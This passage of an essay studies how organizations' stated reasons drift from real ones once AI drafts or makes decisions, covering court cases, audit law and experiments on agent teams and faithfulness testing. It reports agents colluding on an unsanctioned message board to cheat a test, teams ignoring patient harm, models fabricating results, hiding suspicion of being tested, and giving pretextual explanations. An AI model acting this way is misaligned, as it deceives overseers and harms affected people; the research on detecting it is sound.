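Dooling treats a rule as the work of the whole agency and does not expect cabinet secretaries to draft their own. But agencies often give the writing to staff who cannot change the decision. If the director promised Arden the contract in March, an analyst who discovers in April that she cannot write a convincing case for Arden can do little about it. Replacing that analyst with a language model removes very little thinking that could have changed the decision. It removes much more if the director would otherwise have written the report before choosing, or would have listened to the analyst.

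Serge Taylor and Tilcsik described how ceremonial paperwork can come to affect real decisions through the specialists an organization hires to produce it. AI drafting could prevent this. An agency that can generate an impact statement may decide it no longer needs a fisheries scientist, leaving no one on staff to argue for protecting fish. The Department of Transportation had already lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, when it began planning to draft rules with Gemini.

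### The humanities grants

A lawsuit has already tested machine-written reasons for a large set of government decisions. In April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains how DOGE chose them. Two young staff members pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. ChatGPT's whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on cities was "#DEI". The staff acknowledged that they had not examined any of the applications, according to CBS News.

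The government argued in court that ChatGPT's answers had only provided "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. In effect, it was saying that it had not acted on its written reasons. Judge McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026 because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The answers therefore counted as the government's own reasons, and they were unconstitutional.

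The ruling is relevant to the third job of writing, giving a document its standing. It makes officials responsible for the reasons they adopt from a machine. This is compatible with Dooling's view that adopting reasons does not amount to reasoning.

According to the judge, ChatGPT's answers helped determine which grants ended, so these reasons were not detached from the decisions. The case shows a different danger. When reasons take almost no effort to write, an organization can base each of 1,400 decisions on one without anyone having thought about the individual grants. The process also left unusually good evidence, because the officials had to type their criterion into ChatGPT, whereas officials who discriminate seldom write theirs down.

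### What cheap writing and reading make possible

Some organizations leave out good reasons because they don't have time to write them. In 1992, a federal appeals court struck down an OSHA rule that set limits for 428 air pollutants, because the agency had not properly explained the risk from each one. As Stephenson recounts, the court admitted that OSHA lacked the resources to analyze every substance in detail but said that the law required it anyway. With a language model, OSHA might have been able to turn its scientists' notes into 428 explanations. The court would have learned little from these about how much OSHA wanted each limit, but the chemical companies would have had something specific to dispute.

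Agencies could also answer the public more fully. A contributor to Notice & Comment imagines a housing department that uses AI to publish an unusually detailed proposal and reply to more comments individually. The process would look more responsive, whether or not any comment could change the rule. In January 2025, Raso (2025) compared a rule drafted by AI with the Department of Transportation's real one. The AI's reasoning was too cursory, and it gave too much weight to how many comments supported each position. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may no longer have the first fault. The second is more worrying, because anyone can now generate thousands of comments.

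Raso thought AI was more promising for summarizing comments, and agencies have begun to use it that way. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that analyzes comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Ascher suggests agencies could also use a model to look for weaknesses in a draft rule. If officials do this while they are still willing to change the rule, it may make them think harder than writing the draft themselves would have.

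AI can also make long records easier for outsiders to read. A federal judge writing in Judicature tested it on a document-heavy case, using it to find exhibits, summarize testimony and review the parties' submissions. In Stephenson's model, the court understands nothing in the record and can judge only the effort behind it. A court that can check the agency's sources and arithmetic has less need to guess from the number of pages. But companies that oppose a rule can also use AI to attack every detail of it. Agencies already feel they must answer every attack, so both sides may end up writing far more without the judge learning much more.

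Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions to replace the evidence that writing used to provide before they address its other functions, because the people who read and judge documents notice the loss of evidence first. Some universities have turned to oral exams, and one publication now accepts story ideas only by phone. The council could likewise question the transport director in person. This would test whether the director understands the file, but a director who had read it carefully that morning would pass.

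The council could get a better check by having a model compare every purchase the office has made and look for cases where reliability decided one contract but was ignored in the next. That comparison would once have taken an auditor months, and it works even if a machine wrote all the files. But the office could also have a model read its old files before writing a new one, and choose a reason that does not contradict them.

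## Would the pressures behind decoupling act on an organization staffed by AI?

Suppose the city replaces the transport director and the analyst with AI agents, which have no relatives at Arden and no careers to protect. The scoring sheets still might not decide the purchases. Meyer and Rowan explained decoupling mainly by an organization's circumstances, and many of those would stay the same. The council would still expect a comparison of the bids, and it still could not see how the losing firm's machines would have performed.

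Their theory and Brunsson's rely on five conditions: outsiders reward acceptable reasons, their demands conflict, results are hard to judge, inspection is costly, and people don't challenge one another's claims. We can ask whether each condition depends on having human staff. Nobody seems to have studied an AI-staffed organization over a period of years, as Tilcsik studied the budgeting agency, so the evidence comes mostly from short experiments and from laws on automated decisions.

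### Outsiders who reward acceptable reasons

Courts, customers and funders want reasons for decisions whether a person or a machine makes them, and the law sometimes requires more explanation when a machine does. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm should have told her.

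According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

This comes close to requiring the operative reason, since a company cannot comply by giving a reason that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it. But the company still chooses which facts to vary. A bank using the model from the loan experiment could truthfully tell an applicant that a smaller debt would have changed the result, without mentioning that a different religion would have changed it too. That omission would probably break the rule, but the applicant would have no way to know about it. A company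 that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

When a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even if a human takes part in the decision, while the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those a machine makes alone. An employer therefore could not avoid Article 86 by having a manager sign each rejection.

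It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, along with much of the Act, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act to give companies more time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the duties of companies that make or use them, will now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and education. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which does not appear to have been postponed. The right may therefore formally be in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply.

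The delay will also have longer-lasting effects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market by December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities are treated separately. A private employer that buys a hiring system in 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it might avoid those requirements for years.

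Outsiders will probably still demand acceptable reasons when an AI makes the decision. People who lose a job or a loan usually want to know why, and good average results do not explain what happened to them. Courts that insist on the procedure "actually applied" could make it harder to satisfy this demand with a merely plausible reason. Still, outsiders might come to care less about reasons once they know that an AI made the decision. A council could judge its purchasing agent by how often it picks machines that break down, which would reward performance rather than acceptable explanations.

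### Conflicting demands

An office of AI agents would still face local manufacturers who want orders and passengers who want low fares. But Brunsson traced much of organizations' hypocrisy to departments that want different things, so an office where one model did every job might be less hypocritical. The model could apply the same priorities throughout, and the council could read them.

An experiment on teams of AI agents gives reason to doubt this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

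No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. That would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 a patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the sepsis cases.

In some runs, a single agent did all the work, and in others, a project manager divided it among eight programmers, with all nine agents using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. When the agents built a news recommender that had to trade popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

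An organization that uses one model throughout may therefore still settle conflicts inconsistently. Nobody told the team to value money over patients, but dividing the work changed which goal it put first. This resembles the mismatch between Brunsson's sales department and factory, but it is not evidence of organized hypocrisy because the researchers did not compare what the teams promised with what they built.

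An organization staffed by AI would still face conflicting demands, because they come from outside the organization. AI agents could make the trade-off between those demands easier to state, but a written list of priorities would show local manufacturers how low they rank, so the council may prefer not to have one.

### Results that are hard to judge

An organization staffed by AI still would not know how Bexley's machines would have worked in Arden's place. But agents could record each purchase in the same way, track every machine for years, and compare the results with earlier forecasts. This might make it easy to judge work that once seemed too expensive to evaluate.

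New York City's experience with hiring tools shows how much can go wrong even with a simple measurement. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law does not require any particular result.

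*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits and found that 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example, suppose that 25 more people, all of them women, applied without giving their sex. The women's ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and 1.04 if it selected them all. The researchers calculated that 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions, compared with 28 percent if the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

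Some auditors used invented applicants, and in at least one case generated the scores at random. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that contained little or nothing about its own hiring. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to report how many people in each group score above the median, even though employers set their own cut-offs. Most of these practices were legal, so a company could comply with the law without learning whether its tool discriminated, which is means–ends decoupling.

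Just over half of the audits still reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so they were not all reassuring. Better data would make discrimination easier to detect, and an AI-staffed organization could collect some of it cheaply. But it would still be hard to tell whether the employer had hired the best people, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job. This condition should weaken where someone can measure results directly, and persist where nobody can see how the rejected alternatives would have turned out.

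### Costly inspection

Meyer and Rowan noted that inspecting people's work can offend them. An AI agent doesn't need reassurance, though, and an investigator can give it the same case a hundred times. Of the five conditions, this one seems likely to change the most.

Yet easy inspection helps only if somebody inspects carefully. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the department had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the department. The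 audits were short and public, so the effort of inspecting them cannot alone explain why the department missed so much.

Inspectors also need to know which organizations the rules cover. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. So two employers could use identical tools and only one would need an audit.

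In practice, employers decide for themselves which group they belong to, so an employer's own account of how it makes decisions determines whether anyone audits them. An employer can write that its recruiters give a tool's score and an interview equal weight, even if no recruiter has ever overruled the score. The same problem could arise in an AI-staffed organization where a human officially approves every recommendation.

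The law led some employers to stop using the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Enforcement may also improve. After the Comptroller's audit, the department agreed to train staff, fix its handling of complaints and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It is too soon to tell whether these changes will make the audits more informative.

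AI makes decisions easier to examine, but outsiders still need permission to examine them. Inspection is therefore likely to become easier for principals and regulators who have access to the agents, but to remain difficult for everyone else.

### Letting one another's claims stand

The analyst in the transport office kept quiet about the factory visit partly to get along with the director. An AI agent doesn't risk a friendship by pointing out a mistake, so this kind of face-saving should matter less. But models learn from text by people who are often tactful, and they may imitate that tact. Agents can also let a fault pass for reasons unrelated to embarrassment.

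In the sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to notice harm to patients or to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the experiments, agents in teams more often ignored a problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to others. Each agent kept to its assigned task, which is usually what people want from an agent, but no task included the safety of the whole program.

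They then tried several changes to the team's structure. The table gives their estimates for the sepsis task across five models. The last column shows how much of each gain they could attribute to more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change from the ordinary team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
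| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 | 6% |
| A safety lead who could change any part of the program | 26 | 76% |
| Both the specification and the lead | 32 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Review by dedicated reviewers or by the manager was no more reliable.

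Organizations can adopt formal structures such as a safety lead or a published specification for show. Here both changed the work, though the specification alone helped less consistently across models. The lead seems to have succeeded because it had the authority to repair the whole program. The specification made the agents more cautious in their own parts but didn't make them test more. The pattern was broadly similar in the news recommender. When agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise one model's team above the single agent's ethics score.

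The explanation is less certain than the effect. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap in the recommender task. All the agents were Claude models working on short tasks, and no outsider rewarded them for looking safe. The experiment shows that formal structure can govern AI agents' work, but it doesn't establish whether it would keep doing so in an organization that benefited more from having a safety lead than from following the lead's advice.

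Agents can also create a structure that nobody intended. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation of a security incident at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments) had used an unsanctioned message board. Over several days the agents coordinated to cheat on a test. The three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to the report's opening, reposted by beSpacific (2026).

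These agents officially worked separately, but they had an informal organization. In Meyer and Rowan's account, informal coordination keeps the work going, whereas here it served an aim that the agents' principal had not approved. The gap between the official arrangement and the agents' behavior was short-lived, and there is no sign that OpenAI kept the arrangement for appearance's sake, so this was not decoupling in the usual sense. Still, it means an outsider cannot learn how AI agents work together just by reading how someone set them up.

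Embarrassment will probably matter less in an AI-staffed organization, but it can still affect the people who chose the agents. A manager who persuaded the council to replace the purchasing staff has an obvious reason not to look for evidence that it was a mistake. Problems may also go unmentioned because no agent's task covers them.

### Learning what a good reason sounds like

AI models may face a further pressure that Meyer and Rowan did not consider. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which includes many official reasons. A dismissal letter or purchasing file usually doesn't show whether the stated reason drove the decision. Developers then often train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

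A model might reject a loan application because of its informal tone. It could then explain the rejection by citing either the tone or the applicant's debt. A rater who sees only the application and the explanation will probably prefer the one about debt, because debt is a respectable reason to refuse a loan. Training on that rating makes the model more likely to cite debt in similar cases, whether or not debt affected its decision. After many such ratings, the model could become very good at giving acceptable reasons but no better at reporting the actual reasons for its decisions.

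*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the related theoretical argument that training on human preferences may shape an agent's "surface behavior" without changing its choices under real pressure. It therefore recommends that developers pay more attention to the roles, incentives and monitoring around the agent. The argument is about alignment in general, not explanations in particular.

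Experiments have shown that models' explanations often leave out factors that changed their answers, but they have not shown that approval from raters causes these omissions. A model may be unable to detect the factor, or may omit it because people usually omit it when writing about similar decisions. Anthropic's experiment with training on cues did not test the cause directly, because it rewarded the models' answers and not their explanations.

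There are also reasons to expect less of this pressure. Human writing includes accident investigations, confessions and court judgments that expose false reasons. Raters can mark down an explanation that contradicts the facts. Developers can also reward explanations that help someone predict the model's behaviour, as Bakker and Anwar did with some success. Approval could still teach models to give detached reasons, but whether it does, and how strongly, is conjecture.

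If an AI model gives official reasons that differ from its real ones, the habit could spread quickly. DiMaggio and Powell thought that organizations grow alike partly because their professionals have had similar training. A thousand transport offices that used the same model would have staff with identical training, and they might all give the same respectable reason for choices that had different causes. An auditor who compared their files might be reassured by the agreement, but it would be very weak evidence that the stated reasons were the real ones.

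### A record that suits the principals

Principals may themselves want the official reasons for a decision to differ from the real ones. Suppose the council quietly tells its AI purchasing agent to favour a local firm and to write a file that will withstand a complaint from the losing bidder. If the agent obeys, the file will be a pretext even though the agent has no private motive. A human analyst might have refused, or testified later. An AI agent might also refuse, depending on its training and what the council had told it.

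New York's employers had a financial reason not to find out what an audit would show. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a bad audit gives potential plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise struggle to get. The paper did not establish that employers stayed silent for this reason, but a purely financial calculation could favour silence even if the audit was cheap.

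The pressures from outside the organization therefore seem the most likely to last. Outsiders will still want acceptable reasons and make conflicting demands, and they will still be unable to see what would have happened if the organization had chosen differently. Inspection should become easier, and embarrassment among colleagues should matter less. How much these changes matter will depend largely on the principals, who decide what instructions the agents get, which records to keep and who may test the agents. Decoupling is most likely where the principals benefit from having acceptable reasons on file and the people who have to rely on those reasons cannot examine the agents themselves.

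## How could detached reasons be detected in an AI-staffed organization?

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide on loan applications, and the agent writes a reason for each decision. A regulator has permission to examine the agent and wants to know whether its decisions are really based on those reasons. The regulator could try five tests. Investigators have used versions of most of them on people, but some work better on an AI agent and some work worse.

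### Changing one fact and running the case again

The most direct test is to change a fact that is missing from the recorded reasons and see whether the decision changes. The tester needs the original files, the same model with the same instructions, and a guess about which fact might matter.

A tester could take 400 files in which the agent cited only income, debts and credit history. The tester would add just one sentence to each application, saying that the applicant volunteers at a church, and have the agent decide again. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, the tester would also rerun the original files unchanged.

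| Rerun | Refusals that became approvals | Approvals that became refusals | Net gain in approvals | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the church sentence | 60 | 12 | 48 files, or 12% | 32 |
| With nothing changed | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain a difference between paired yes-or-no results. It excludes the 328 files in which the decision stayed the same. If the sentence made no difference, about half of the other 72 decisions should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which is (60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 2,304 / 72 = 32. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 32 or more less than once in ten million.

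The sentence therefore affected the agent's decisions, and the recorded reasons omit this cause. But the tester can't tell which applications the sentence decided. Twelve refusals became approvals when nothing had changed, so about 12 of the 60 would probably have flipped anyway.

To test a single decision, the tester has to run the case many times. If the agent approves an application in 3 of 30 runs without the sentence and 27 of 30 with it, the sentence would probably have changed that decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues investigated individual cases this way in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

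Models also react to changes in wording that should not matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 medical questions and found that switching the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of its answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 percent. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant.

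The tester should therefore also try adding a harmless sentence of the same length. If a sentence about the weather flips 30 loan decisions each way, the total of 60 flips is not far below the 72 from the church sentence, but the net effect is zero. A strong imbalance between the two directions is better evidence than a large number of flips.

This test finds only factors that someone thinks to try. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest factors. To check how much their method missed, they wrote secret preferences into another model's instructions, and the method found 85 percent of them. It missed the rest because the model that read the explanations mistook ordinary financial terms for a mention of the secret factor. Trying many factors produces more false alarms, so the researchers divided their 5 percent threshold by the number of factors. For 50 factors, this would raise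 the required statistic from 3.84 to about 10.8, and the church sentence would still pass.

The tester can also check the reason the agent recorded. If the agent says it refused a loan because the file lacked proof of income, the tester can add the proof and see whether the agent approves. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small models that chose between films or people after reading short profiles. When a model said a rejected profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added that fact. In the main comparison, the odds that the added fact changed the model's choice were about 3.6 times the odds for an irrelevant sentence, so the stated reasons seem to have had some effect. The result was not significant with a second group of models or when the original models had more options. About a third of the specific complaints were also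 wrong because the "missing" fact was already in the profile, an error a tester could catch without rerunning the model.

### Looking for patterns across files

A tester who cannot run the agent can still compare its decisions, given a large set of files with the facts, reasons and results. Suppose the agent's stated reason for refusing one applicant was that her debts were 45 percent of her income, but it approved 30 people with similar incomes and higher debts. Her debts alone were probably not enough to cause the refusal. Courts make the same kind of comparison with a handful of employees, but a computer can compare every loan file with every other.

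Comparing the wording of the reasons given for opposite decisions can also help detect detached reasons. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning usually stayed much the same, and only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. If a bank's approvals and refusals contain nearly identical analysis, something outside that analysis probably determined the outcome.

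Patterns across files can mislead when the data leave out a legitimate factor, such as a guarantee from the applicant's parents. They can also look reassuring if the agent chose its reasons to fit its old files. Comparing files is therefore better for finding factors to test with reruns than for proving what caused a decision.

### Finding out when the agent settled on an answer

If the agent opened the credit report only after telling a broker that it would approve the loan, the report probably did not cause the approval. The judges in the Makah whaling case compared dates in much the same way. The tester needs complete logs of the agent's work and can still miss an earlier trial run that nobody logged.

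With a language model, the tester can also interrupt the analysis and demand an immediate answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning after each step to find the point at which it settles on its final answer. Doing this for every step takes a lot of compute, so the paper trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognize that point. The probe worked across several model families. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a similar probe to look for a yes-or-no answer just before the model starts to reason. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats earlier studies as having established that activations can contain the answer at that stage.

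An early answer may still be open to change. A loan officer who expects to approve an application may reconsider after finding an unpaid debt. To see whether the agent's analysis could have changed the result, the tester can add an unpaid debt that the bank's policy treats as serious to the credit report, which the agent reads after it seems to have settled on approval. If the agent still approves the loan, the analysis was probably a formality. This test would not reveal whether the agent left an important factor out of its reasons, which can happen even when its decision stays open to change until the end.

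### Comparing what the agent tells different people

The tester can compare the explanations the agent gives to the applicant, the branch manager and other agents. If the agent tells the applicant her debts were too high but tells the manager the branch had reached its lending limit, at least one explanation is incomplete.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared agents' public positions in debates with their off-the-record answers. In a debate about submitting an academic manuscript, an agent running on Claude Opus changed its public position. Off the record, it wrote that it still believed the manuscript could have been submitted responsibly, but that a senior coauthor's endorsement had made it "too costly to push back further".

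A model's private answer may not give the real reason either. The model wrote that answer for a reader too, and it can imitate the way people confide in each other. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' accounts of who was responsible for a joint decision were largely unrelated to how they had compromised.

An agent may also have a good reason to tell people different things. *Trilemma* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents saw messages indicating that a data scientist did not want to work with Bob, and Bob's agent then had to report to him. In 32 such reports, the agent told him 19 times, hedged 10 times, left the matter out twice and denied it once. An agent that hedged might have been protecting a confidence. A bank's agent could tell a manager about a fraud warning but withhold it from the applicant. The tester therefore needs to know what each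 audience was entitled to hear. Matching explanations prove little, since an agent can give everyone the same pretext.

### Predicting new decisions from old reasons

If the recorded reasons are accurate, reading them should help someone predict what the agent will do next. To test this, a tester gives one reader an old application and the agent's decision, gives another reader the same material plus the agent's reason, and asks both to predict the agent's decision on a similar application. If the first reader is right 80 percent of the time and the second 85 percent, the reasons reduced prediction errors by 25 percent, from 20 percent of cases to 15 percent.

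Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases on subjects such as heart disease and employee turnover. Other language models served as the readers. The explanations provided between 11 and 37 percent of the possible gain in the readers' accuracy. But roughly 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every reader predicted the new decision wrongly. For example, GPT-5.2 decided that a car should drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, saying that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

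A reason can also predict decisions well but leave out a cause, as when the applicant's debt looked worse because of their religion. The tester can expose the omission by including new applications that differ in religion, but again someone must first suspect that religion matters.

The results also leave it unclear whether a model has more information about its own reasons than an outsider does. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers. But Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and found that a different model with the same training predicted that behaviour equally well.

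### What is easier and harder than with people

A tester can have an AI model judge the same loan application again with no memory of the first time, which is impossible with a human loan officer. In Rastogi's experiment, small models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 reruns with unchanged text, using a setting that always selects the most probable next piece of text. For any applicant, a tester can also create a comparison application that is identical except for the detail being tested.

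But if the bank's agent normally runs with some randomness, the tester has to keep that randomness and repeat each case many times. Asking for an explanation before the choice can also change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models about affordable housing, sometimes requiring an explanation first. When it did, the choices matched the models' direct answers only 65 to 79 percent of the time. A tester who asks for reasons when the bank did not, or in a different order, may be studying a different decision from the one the bank's agent made.

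Banks also replace their models. If the bank installed a new version in June, reruns in July show how the new version decides, which may not be how the old one decided in May. Testing the old decisions requires the bank or its supplier to keep the old model, its instructions, its tools and the documents it used.

Memory causes a similar problem. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends rerunning a case in a new context, because seeing its original answer may bias the model. But if the agent keeps notes between cases, it may have refused someone partly because the three previous borrowers had defaulted. A rerun with an empty memory would remove that cause, so the tester has to restore the notes as they were just before the decision. This is possible only if the bank saved them.

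Detection is even harder when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent summarizes each application and another decides after reading only the summary. If the first describes members of one religion less warmly, the second will approve fewer of them without knowing anyone's religion. The summary doesn't mention religion, so a tester can't find the bias by changing the applicant's religion in the second agent's input. The tester has to change it in the original application and rerun both agents. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found that its agents moved towards their partners about as much as people did but showed little of people's mutual adjustment. It recommends examining agents' behaviour trial by trial, because looking only at a group's results can mislead.

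An agent may also recognize a test and behave differently. It may not write down that it recognized the test, so researchers have looked for signs of recognition in its activations.

### Reading reasons from a model's internal activity

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, presents a method for turning activations into English. The method trains two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering numbers close to the originals. In the finished versions, the recovered numbers accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. That figure measures how much information the descriptions carry, not how many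 of their statements are true. On a classification task that checked the descriptions against known facts, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86 percent, up from 83 percent early in training.

Anthropic used the method on a safety test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer. Claude refused, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found signs that Claude suspected a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote down that suspicion. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed about the same. A regulator should therefore use real loan files where it can, and make any altered ones look ordinary.

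These descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the training does not penalize a false addition as long as the second model can still recover the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as a number plate identifies a car but not its destination. They worry that a regulator might treat such a description as testimony, or its absence as proof of innocence.

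The method has so far done poorly at explaining why a model made a particular decision. Karvonen and colleagues asked a strong model to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's, did not improve its predictions. Anthropic's tool usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but its descriptions explicitly presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that affected behaviour.

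Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the method's results on most of their tests, but not its ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The method shows more promise for detecting made-up results. The researchers gave a model clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes revealed the invention, and wrongly suggested one in only about 1 percent of honest cases. A regulator may therefore be able to learn that an agent's record is false before it can learn the real reason for the decision.

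Changing an activation gives stronger evidence than reading it. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Karvonen and Marks similarly removed the effect of race and gender from hiring decisions. But tracing the steps behind a single answer takes a lot of human work, so a regulator could do it for only a few disputed loans.

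### Giving the writer and the checker different information

An organization can also try to catch unsupported reasons before they enter its files by having one agent check another's work, but the checker may be too easily convinced. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers. When a plausible explanation accompanied an answer, the judges rejected it 12 to 14 percentage points less often on average. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones. A checker at the bank should therefore form its own view of the application before reading the agent's reason.

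*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that limits what each agent can see. An agent called the Composer writes a draft from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100 for how well it argues and meets the assignment. The Critic's software has no function for retrieving the sources, so it cannot use them to fill gaps in the argument. A draft that scores below about 85 goes back to the Composer with comments.

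The system worked on 474 projects and completed 327, at an average cost of 29 cents. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and marked 381 (52 percent) as fabricated, meaning each contained at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with full scores, the Critic's score rose by about 25 points on average between the first and last drafts.

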